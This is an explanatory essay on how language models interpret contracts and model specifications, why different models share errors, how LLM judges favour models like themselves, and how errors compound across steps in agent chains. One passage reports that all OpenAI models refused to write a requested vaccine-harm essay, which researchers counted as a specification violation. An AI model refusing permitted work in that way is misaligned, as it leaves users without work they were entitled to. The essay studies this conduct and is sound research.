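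Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, chose the right outcome 88% of the time across three contracts, compared with 59% for lawyers, 55% for lay readers and 25% expected from guessing. The models did worse when a follow-up question asked about the limits or the price in the hidden clause. They answered both the main question and the follow-up correctly 54% of the time, compared with about 26% for people. In a dispute over surplus bottles, all 84 runs that got the main question right got the follow-up wrong. Nearly all of them chose the price printed elsewhere in the contract, although the hidden clause set a different one.

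Much of the models' success came from knowing what contracts usually say. When the researchers withheld the contract and gave only its title, accuracy fell to 68%, still far above chance. For the concert contract, accuracy fell almost to chance, so the models had clearly used the text in that case. In a separate set of 60 agreements, the models picked the winning side 76% of the time from a description of the dispute alone, and 82% when they also had the contract.

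This reliance on convention is a weakness when the parties have agreed something unusual. On 119 recent contracts, the models chose the right outcome 87% of the time. Their accuracy was 94% when the hidden clause followed the normal market or legal rule and 60% when it did not, although another model decided which clauses were normal. All six models missed the same five clauses, each of which reversed a convention. One of these clauses allowed a licensee to pass on its rights to anyone without the licensor's consent. A model that tends to treat receipt as the usual meaning of "notification" would likewise be wrong if the supplier's contract counts from the date of sending.

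Arbel and Hoffman note that 60% is still higher than any group of people they tested scored, but those people never read the 119 contracts, so the comparison is loose. Their method answers the objection that nobody can ever check a model's interpretation. It applies less well to *Snell*, where nobody had hidden a definition of "landscaping". The test shows that models are good at predicting what parties wrote, which could help a court fill a gap in a contract. It doesn't show what a vague word covers when the parties never considered the question. Arbel and Hoffman want judges to treat a model's predictions as evidence that the other side can contest, rather than defer to them.

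### Rules written for AI systems

AI developers also write rules that models have to interpret. A model specification, sometimes called a constitution, sets out how a developer wants its models to behave. Developers use these documents in training, often by having a model judge whether answers follow the rules, so a vague clause can affect both the judgments and the training.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for situations where principles conflict. They drew random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier researchers had identified in Claude's conversations, and had models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve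 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests.

The researchers then had Claude 4 Opus write a scale for each request, from 0 for an answer that strongly opposes a value to 6 for one that strongly favours it, and place every answer on the scale. The disagreement score is

D = max(SD(value 1), SD(value 2)),

where SD is the standard deviation of the models' scores on each value. If half the models scored 3 and half scored 6 on one value, and they differed less on the other, D would be 1.5, which was the threshold for high disagreement. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial divergence across most of the models.

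The researchers used OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one then public, to test whether disagreement pointed to faults in the rules. They gave the full document to three judge models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had them decide whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. They would have agreed on about 52% by chance, because they objected to about 40% of the answers on average. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.42.

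Some of the disagreements between the models came from different readings of a clause. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 judged that the curriculum met the specification's requirement of factual accuracy because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet found a violation because it deliberately omitted well-established science. Both readings are defensible, since the principle doesn't specify whether a selective account can be accurate.

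Claude 4 Sonnet flagged more answers than the other judges overall, but it was not always stricter. When a model explained a simplified system for assessing loans, o3 flagged the answer for breaching the clause "Avoid regulated advice" because it lacked a disclaimer, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it as educational. A developer therefore couldn't correct for the difference between these judges just by assuming that one is always harsher.

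### From disagreement to a faulty rule

In the scenarios where the five OpenAI models disagreed most, all five failed the compliance check 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. An answer failed if most of the judges considered it non-compliant or ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues reason that when models try different approaches under a clear rule, at least one should comply. If all fail, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. For example, OpenAI's specification told models to assume that users have good intentions, but it also restricted dangerous information. When a request could serve either research or harm, a model may have to break one principle or the other.

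The inference is stronger when the models were trained on the same specification. Claude and GPT-4.1 may disagree only because their developers want different things, but this can't explain a disagreement between two OpenAI models. All five OpenAI models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, on 3.6% of those where the full set of twelve models disagreed, and on 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed with one another. These results support the inference, but not decisively, because the difference between the last two figures is small enough to be chance.

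Disagreement between models is a good way to choose which scenarios a person should inspect, because joint failures were roughly 14 times as common in high-disagreement scenarios, but it doesn't prove that a clause is defective. Even within one company, models differ in size and training, and a small model may misapply a clear rule. A difficult request could also cause both the disagreement and the failures without any fault in the text. In about 90% of the high-disagreement scenarios, at least one model passed.

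Using models as judges weakens the inference further. Claude 4 Opus both wrote and applied the scales behind the disagreement scores, so any difference it overlooked would not count. In the compliance check, o3 judged some of its own answers. The results also depend heavily on how the researchers combined the verdicts. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the rate of joint failure in the high-disagreement scenarios rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias from using Claude models, and say they cannot conclude that gaps in specifications are the only cause of the divergence.

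Models can also agree when there is a problem in the rules. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation because the specification called for models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. But the models may have been following its principle of factual accuracy. A search based only on disagreement between models would have missed this conflict.

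### When agreement hides an open question

A developer could respond to disagreement by rewriting a clause until the model judges agree. He et al., whose work Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss, propose this for constitutional rules of the kind Anthropic uses. They had a panel of models apply the rules to a set of scenarios, and the panel disagreed about "humanity's benefit" in 85% of them. They would either make the rules less open-ended or restrict how models may interpret them.

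Clarifying the rule should work well for the clause on regulated advice. OpenAI knows, or can decide, whether an educational example needs a disclaimer, and can tell the judges in one more sentence. "Humanity's benefit" is different because people have reasonable moral disagreements about it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that rewriting the rule until models converge would hide a moral choice behind what looks like a neutral application of the text. They think convergence could be more troubling than divergence, because a unanimous verdict suggests that only one reading was possible.

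Such a verdict would be a case of ambiguity collapse, the silent choice of one legitimate meaning over others. Their example from public administration is an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to find library books that a new law prohibited for depicting "sex acts". Some passages in the Bible make it a borderline case. A plain yes or no would hide this from the officials, who would not know they had a decision to make.

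When a court settles an open question, it normally gives reasons, the public knows who decided, and the losing side can often appeal. A court can also leave the question open, as the Eleventh Circuit did with "landscaping" when it decided the case on another ground. ChatGPT had no other ground to use, because Newsom had asked it only about the word.

The argument about ambiguity collapse is conceptual and includes no estimate of how often it happens. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) come closer to measuring it in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*. They asked 500 people and 26 models about 25 "reasonable" quantities, which the law often leaves vague on purpose, such as how many days someone may take to accept a business contract with no deadline. About half the people gave a reasonable amount and the others gave an ideal one, while each model gave a reasonable amount 20 times.

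The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human answers but varied less, and models occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The researchers removed extreme answers from both groups, which probably made the difference in variation look smaller than it was, because human answers were more spread out to begin with. The prompt may have made the difference look larger by requiring only a number, so models could not indicate that the answer depends on the circumstances.

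The choice of a single answer can also favour one side. Patel and colleagues found that the models tended to give answers more favourable to governments and corporations than people did. Their answers were also closer to those of respondents who were white, male, older or more educated. These findings, which the researchers describe as initial, matter for any proposal to replace a survey with a model, because ordinary meaning is supposed to reflect the whole public.

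Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) suggest that a judge could ask a model for the arguments for and against each reading of a term and then evaluate them, instead of asking the model what the term means. A lawyer with the supplier's notice could ask for the best case for counting from 2 March and for counting from 6 March, then check both against the contract.

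## Why different models make the same mistakes

A lawyer could also ask two models about the deadline and trust a date they both give. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two models can disagree often and still make many of the same mistakes.

The table compares two pairs of models, where each model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly. In the first pair, the models' errors are unrelated. In the second, both models are wrong on 12% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those.

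| Outcome | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| One right, one wrong | 32% | 16% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| Total disagreement | 35% | 21% |

The second pair still disagrees on about one question in five, and both pairs' disagreement rates fall within the 16% to 38% that Yang and Wang found on exam questions. You therefore can't tell from a rate in that range whether two models share their errors. Agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer for the second pair, because the answers they agree on are wrong 9% of the time, compared with 2% for the first pair.

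### How often models share a wrong answer

The second column is close to what researchers find. Kim and colleagues used three sets of data. The first was the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. This is the source of the 60% match rate mentioned earlier for pairs of models that were both wrong, where chance would give one third. The second was the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Most of these questions have ten options, and the match rate averaged 42%, against 13% by chance. The third was ratings by 20 models of how well 60 resumes fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the pairings of resume and job themselves and treated the gap between a model's rating and their own as its error. These errors had a correlation of about 0.65 between typical models from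 different companies.

Some of the matches are hard to explain. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those questions. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

A regression estimated how much each characteristic affects how often two models match, holding the others fixed. On the Hugging Face data, having the same developer raised the match rate by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by 7.6. Models of similar size also matched more. The architecture figure probably includes the effect of shared starting weights, because many models on that leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of the same base model and the regression has no separate term for this.

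More accurate models matched more often, even when they came from different developers. On Helm, the regression predicts a match rate of 60% for two models of average accuracy and 74% for two that are each one standard deviation above average. On the Hugging Face data, the rates are 40% and 45%.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA, their measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. A preliminary analysis suggested that switching to an architecture such as Mamba might not be enough to make the mistakes more varied.

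There is a less worrying explanation for part of this trend. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, as 30 March was for the supplier's deadline, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may choose the wrong answers closest to the truth. They add that questions also vary in difficulty, but Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty alone is probably not the cause. Tempting wrong answers could still be part of the cause, because easy questions can have them too.

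Some apparent shared errors are caused by faults in the test. Bradley looked at 37 models' answers to a test of over 12,000 questions and found seven questions on which at least 36 of the models chose the same option marked wrong. For six of the seven, either the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Seven questions are too few to explain a pattern across thousands, but they are a reason to check the key when every model gives the same supposedly wrong answer.

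### Grading, training and hiring

Developers often have one model grade another because human graders are slow and expensive. If both models make the same mistake, the grader marks it as correct.

A judge that treats its own answers as the key gives a model credit for sharing its mistakes and marks it down for correct answers that the judge missed. For example, a judge that is right on 80% of questions might grade a model that is right on 60%. If both are wrong on 16% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the model gets credit for the 56% that both got right and another 9.6% that both got wrong in the same way, for a score of about 66%. A second model is right on 90% of questions, and both it and the judge are wrong on 8%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the second model scores only about 83%. The judge therefore measures a gap of about 17 points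 between the two models, when the true gap is 30.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used leading models as judges. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. The preference extended beyond a judge's own family. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. This doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Proving that would require making a model less similar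 to the judge without making it worse, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

Differences between models can be useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, and they gained most on tasks where the larger and smaller models' mistakes had overlapped least.

Shared judgments also matter when many organisations use different models for the same decision. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% doesn't measure unfair rejections. But an applicant whom one model underrates can't count on another to correct the mistake.

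### Sixteen models and 1.69 readings

Models can also give similar readings when there is no single correct answer. Vega-Barbas and colleagues asked sixteen models from ten families to interpret fifteen short, invented psychotherapy cases. Each model had to explain the patient's difficulties as an experienced supervisor might, without seeing the other models' answers. Across 450 runs, the sixteen answers had an average Vendi Score of 1.69, which means they were as varied as 1.69 completely different texts.

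The researchers then took sixteen answers from a single model to the same case. These scored 1.43, so using sixteen models instead of one added only about a quarter of a reading. The true gain may be somewhat larger, because the single model's answers included runs with the list of ten schools of therapy to choose from in different orders, which probably made the answers more varied.

Before generating any data, the team registered its main hypothesis that the identity of the model would affect how far an answer lay from the others. The results supported this, with identity accounting for 47% of the variance in that distance. But a model that stood out in one panel did not necessarily stand out in another. GPT-4o was the furthest from the rest in 67% of runs in an earlier panel of three, but in only 20% of runs here.

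The comparison with a single model and the test behind the finding that models did not disagree more about cases designed to be open to interpretation were both added later. The seven open cases averaged a score of 1.68, and six cases designed to have a shared but ineffective interpretation averaged 1.70. The subject of the case made more difference, with scores from 1.63 for trauma to 1.77 for depression. Only the therapist who wrote the cases had judged how open they were, so the models may have failed to detect the openness, or the cases may have been less open than intended.

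The study's design probably lowered the scores. Every model followed the same template, which fixed the role, sections, length and list of therapies. The list seems to have had little effect, since the score was 1.70 in the runs where models agreed least on a therapy and 1.64 where they agreed most, but nobody tested the effects of the rest of the template. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could, and models might have reached more varied conclusions with it on.

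The similarity measure may matter most, because it compared embeddings of whole answers, and two answers about the same patient can have similar embeddings even when they give different causes. The average cosine similarity between answers was about 0.90. The score of 1.69 therefore doesn't mean that the sixteen models gave fewer than two different explanations. The comparison with 1.43 is more informative, because the template and the embeddings affected both figures.

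### Possible causes

The simplest explanation for shared mistakes is that models learn from much of the same text. If most of the web repeats an error, models from rival companies will all learn it. The experiment by Michaelov and colleagues supports this indirectly, since models with different architectures made very similar word predictions after training on the same text. The experiment did not test whether the models also gave the same wrong answers to questions.

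Models can share general biases as well as particular false beliefs. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open models on 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at around two million. Even with this common trend removed, the models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. An audit found possible mistakes in the reference answers to 5.5% of the questions, too few to be the main cause. The paper lists shared knowledge from similar text and properties of the questions themselves among the remaining possible explanations, but its data can't separate the two.

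Similar post-training could make models more alike, because developers tend to reward the same qualities, such as clear and confident answers. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and shared mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Vega-Barbas and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karouzos and co-authors that traces the loss of variety in models' output to the data used in post-training, rather than to settings such as temperature.

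Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) would pass on mistakes more directly. If a developer trains a new model on answers from an older one that always counts the supplier's 30 days from the date on the notice, the new model will probably learn to do the same. Developers don't always disclose this kind of training, so how much it contributes is hard to judge. Goel and colleagues left out pairs of models from the same developer, partly to limit the influence of distillation, and the trend remained.

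Models from the same company often share only slightly more errors than models from different companies, which suggests that developers' private data and methods are not the main cause. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish pairs from the same family from other pairs. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between errors was about 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. Each of the three pairs with the highest correlations combined models from different companies, and the highest was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests that shared errors come from something common to the whole industry, or from the questions themselves. Nobody has yet measured how shared errors change when only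 the overlap in training data varies.

### Are models converging on one picture of the world?

A more ambitious explanation is that different models develop similar representations, the patterns of activation inside a model when it processes an input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that neural networks' representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks learn from different data or different kinds of data, such as text and images. It attributes this convergence to larger models and more varied data and tasks.

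A shared and accurate picture of reality would explain why models give the same right answers, but it could explain shared mistakes only if it were wrong in the same places. Usama and Chang found that models' activations were more similar on problems that most models failed (a CKA of 0.897) than on those that most models solved (0.830). In mathematics, though, the pattern was reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Similar activations were also a poor predictor of whether two models would agree, so they don't seem to be enough to produce a shared mistake.

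Critics doubt that the convergence is as strong as it first appeared. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons larger networks can look more alike when they aren't. Similarity measures such as CKA give even unrelated networks a score above zero, and that score rises with the number of activations per layer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score by luck.

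To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the inputs so that the two networks' activations no longer belonged to the same items, recalculated the score each time, and treated any score within the resulting range as zero. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure between language and vision models disappeared, but the agreement about which items were close neighbours remained.

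Even that agreement may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared the ten nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model found for matching images and captions. The models shared 13.5% of neighbours when there were 1,024 items to choose from, but only 0.8% when there were 15 million. In a small collection, both models may have the same car picture as a neighbour simply because it is the only other car. This weakens the claim about text and images, but it matters less for shared mistakes among language models, because agreement between models of the same kind stayed stable as the collection grew.

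*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 language models with one another. The models' rankings of the distances between sentences had a correlation of about 0.53 across all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 for the closest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues found that agreement remained among neighbours, which seems to conflict with this result, but such measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale (*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, 2026). Two models can agree on which sentences are close to a given one and still disagree about how close each is.

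This suggests that two models would represent the supplier's notice similarly, as a commercial letter about a deadline, but would be less likely to agree on how it differs from a near copy without the words "unless otherwise agreed". However, Wu and Khosla found that altering logical scope, such as what the word "not" applies to, reduced the similarity between models the most, so models share at least some fine distinctions about a sentence's logic. On this evidence, convergence could contribute to shared mistakes, but overlapping data and similar post-training are more direct explanations.

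### What a panel of models is worth

Whatever the cause, shared errors reduce the value of asking several models. If n readers have equally variable errors and every pair has an error correlation of r, the variance of their average error is

V/n × (1 + (n − 1)r),

where V is the variance of one reader's error. For m independent readers it would be V/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent readers that the panel is worth:

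m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Sixteen models with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 1.6 independent models. Adding more models barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 1.67 here. The pair with shared errors at the start of this section has a correlation of 0.5, so those two models are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, it cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research.

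| Panel | Error correlation | Independent readers it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine different models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič: 30 answers, different models | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič: 30 answers, same model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint*: three different models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The 1.6 for sixteen models is close to the psychotherapy study's 1.69 only by coincidence. The Vendi Score measures how varied the models' writing is, not whether it is correct, so sixteen varied essays could all contain the same mistake. Putting the essays' average similarity of 0.90 into the formula for a panel would give 1.1, not 1.69.

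The formula applies to averages of numbers and is only a rough guide to majority votes. It also leaves out any bias that all the models share, which averaging can't remove. In the estimation study, combining 30 answers from one model reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams made up of just one of them, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

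Similarly, a vote among several models was at best barely more accurate than the best single model. Kohli's panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of one set of sentence pairs, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% for a vote among 15 models and 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence of combined knowledge, because at least one of 15 random guesses would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions.

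A user often doesn't know which model is best, so a panel can still be a reasonable precaution against choosing a poor one. Kohli's results may also overstate how often the models were wrong. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and the sample deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may have been defensible readings. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors, because even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

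Kohli estimates that a panel of people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent readers. This comparison favours people, partly because the answer key came from their own labels. The calculation also drew ten labels at random from the pool for each item, so it could not detect people who tend to make the same mistakes.

A panel may be more useful for finding doubtful answers than for correcting them. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, the panel was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one disagreed. A person who checked only the items with disagreement would have seen about 250 of the panel's 280 wrong answers. They would have had to check 681 of the 1,000 items, though, and would have missed the 29 or so errors on which all nine models agreed.

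## How error rates combine over many steps

When a panel of models misses a mistake, the next step takes it as input. If each step has a probability p of being correct, and the final result is right only if every step is, the probability of a correct result after n steps is pⁿ. If the three models in the supplier's chain are each right 99% of the time, the final instruction is right 97% of the time. A chain of 100 such steps succeeds 37% of the time. Raising the accuracy of each step to 99.9% increases that to 90%.

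The same formula gives the number of steps a chain can run before its chance of success falls to some level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A chain has a 50% chance of finishing without an error at 69 steps if each step is 99% accurate, and at 693 steps if each is 99.9% accurate. A gain of 0.9 percentage points per step therefore lets a chain run ten times as long with the same chance of success. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short tasks understate progress.

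The formula assumes that steps fail independently, that the error rate per step never changes, that any error ruins the result, and that no later step repairs one. In 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun used much the same assumptions to argue that language models have a basic flaw. If each token has a small chance of making the answer unacceptable, and later tokens can't fix it, the chance of an acceptable answer falls exponentially with length. At 0.1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be acceptable 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts.

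Models now write long answers that are often correct, so either the error rate per token is far lower than that or some of the assumptions are wrong. Replies such as *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) question the exponential form. Sinha and colleagues adopt LeCun's assumptions only as a simplification, and point out that a model's accuracy changes over a long task and that the model may correct its own mistakes. For example, a model that has written "1 May" can still add that it meant 1 April.

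### Repair and access to the source

Suppose a step spoils a correct claim with probability e and repairs a wrong one with probability r. If a(t) is the share of documents in which the claim is correct after t steps, then

a(t+1) = a(t)(1 − e) + (1 − a(t))r.

If each step spoils a correct claim with probability e and repairs a wrong one with probability r, the share of correct claims levels off at r/(e + r), where each step repairs as many claims as it spoils. With e = 0.02 and r = 0.10, the share settles at 83%. Most of the fall comes early, with 88% still correct after ten steps and 85% after twenty. Without repair, only 13% would be correct after 100 steps, and the share would keep falling towards zero. Halving the error rate or doubling the repair rate would each raise the final level to 91%, because that level depends only on the ratio of the two rates.

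This model counts a document as correct if the claim is right at the end, even if it was wrong at an earlier step. That suits a summary that nobody uses until it is finished, but not a chain in which an early step pays an invoice or sends an order.

The model also treats r as a fixed number, but a step can only repair what it has some means of knowing. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes this precise. Let X be the source, Y the output of the first step, and Z the output of a second step that sees only Y. Then

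I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The second step can preserve what Y reveals about the source or lose some of it, but it can't add to it.

For example, suppose half of a supplier's notices contain an exception, so it takes one bit to say whether a given notice has one. A model that reports this correctly 90% of the time passes on 0.53 bits. If a second model copies that report with the same accuracy, its output is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. In the supplier's chain, the software passed on only a date. If the date has no connection with the exception, it carries no information about whether the notice contained one, and no later model could work that out from the date.

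The theorem doesn't apply to a later step that opens the original notice, because that step sees more than Y. It also allows a later step to correct errors when the message contains some redundancy. If a summary reads "1 May, 30 days from 2 March", a later model can correct the month from the other figures.

Outside knowledge can improve accuracy too. If 95% of the supplier's notices contain the exception, a drafting model that always adds it will be right 95% of the time. But it adds the exception regardless of what the particular notice says, so it has the same weakness as the models that guessed hidden contract clauses from convention.

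### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

One mistake can also make the next more likely. Suppose a model starts with a 1% error rate, and each mistake adds two percentage points to the rate for all later steps. Over 100 steps, this raises the expected number of mistakes from 1 to 3.1. The chance of making no mistakes is still 37%, because the rate doesn't change until the first one occurs. The feedback therefore matters when a result is still usable after one mistake but not after several, and makes no difference when a single mistake ruins the result.

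Sinha and colleagues tested whether error rates rise over many steps, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, they supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result.

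To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers altered the record of the model's earlier answers. When they made all the earlier answers correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy fell, and this effect was no weaker in larger models.

Models that reason before answering did not have this weakness. GPT-5 could carry out over 2,100 steps in a single turn and Claude 4 Sonnet could carry out 432, while DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning could not complete even four steps. These are 2025 models, and their successors can probably go further.

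*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) describes a related problem in older text generators. In training, a model learns to continue text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. If the error rate were constant, the total number of errors would grow in proportion to the text's length. The paper concludes that errors accumulate faster than that.

A chain of separate models avoids part of the problem because each model can start with a short input instead of a long record of earlier work. But if that input contains a mistake, the model may have nothing to check it against.

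### A few hard steps, or a few hard documents

An average error rate doesn't show where the errors fall. If 98 steps in a 100-step chain never fail and the other two fail half the time, the average error rate is 1%, but the chain succeeds 25% of the time. It would succeed 37% of the time if every step had a 1% error rate. Adding 900 steps that never fail would leave the 25% unchanged, while a 1,000-step chain with a 1% error rate at every step would succeed 0.004% of the time.

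Another weakness in LeCun's argument is that many tokens are easy to get right. Once a model has decided to count from the day the notice arrived, the date follows from simple arithmetic. The chance of an error in the whole answer may therefore depend much more on the number of difficult decisions than on the number of tokens.

Differences between documents can also make a chain seem to become more reliable as it goes on, even though the error rate for each document stays the same. Suppose half the documents are so clear that no step ever misreads them, while each step has a 2% chance of misreading each of the others. The average error rate at the first step is again 1%, but 57% of the documents come through 100 steps correctly. By the last step, clear documents make up nearly nine in ten of those still correct, so the average error rate among the still-correct documents has dropped to about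 0.24%.

The same effect complicates a debate about AI agents, which carry out long tasks by taking many actions. The research organisation METR tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and measured each task's length by the time people needed to complete it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard rate could explain the results fairly well. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of a task if it has not failed already, with minutes measured in human working time.

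If the hazard rate is constant, each agent has a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. It would reach 80% success on tasks about a third of an hour long, and 99% on tasks about a seventieth of an hour long. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not good at recovering from mistakes.

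The measured drop was somewhat steeper where success rates were high. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time on tasks of 59 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. More generally, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the tests, reports that the task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeeded 50% of the time.

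Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/c)ᵏ).

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, c sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Persuaded by these results, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the rate probably falls during a task rather than staying constant.

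But a falling curve could come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as it did with the mixture of documents. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that the curves in this debate can't rule it out. Even a rate that rises within every task can produce a falling curve overall if the tasks differ enough in difficulty.

Repeated runs of the same task can show whether an agent's failures are spread evenly across tasks or concentrated in some of them. Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks. If it has an even chance on every task, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always completes half the tasks and never completes the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with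 about 60% expected if the runs were independent, so failures cluster in particular tasks.

Zhao used these repeats to separate differences between tasks from changes within them, and found no evidence that the hazard rate falls during a task. For five leading models in METR's first data release, including o3 and GPT-5, the results suggested that the rate rises for at least part of the task. In a later release, this result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually been timed on. The method also assumes that the mix of difficulty is the same at every task length, which the data can't confirm. A rising rate might only mean that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people.

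A good fit also doesn't show that tasks are chains of steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like an opponent's rating in chess, and explains the data about as well. The choice of curve greatly affects estimates of what agents can do reliably. Ord notes that the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's own curve. An experiment like the running total, which makes one task longer while keeping its steps the same, is better evidence of how errors build up within a task.

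### Voting at every step

Repeating each step and taking a vote can stop an error before it reaches the next handoff. If three models are each right 99% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, at least two of them are right 99.97% of the time:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.9997.

If each model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and the mistakes are independent, a majority vote among three models raises the chance of success over 100 steps from 37% to 97%. But a vote can't correct a mistake that all three models make. If all three share half of their mistakes, the chance of success drops to about 60%. Different models do share many of their mistakes, so 97% is a best case.

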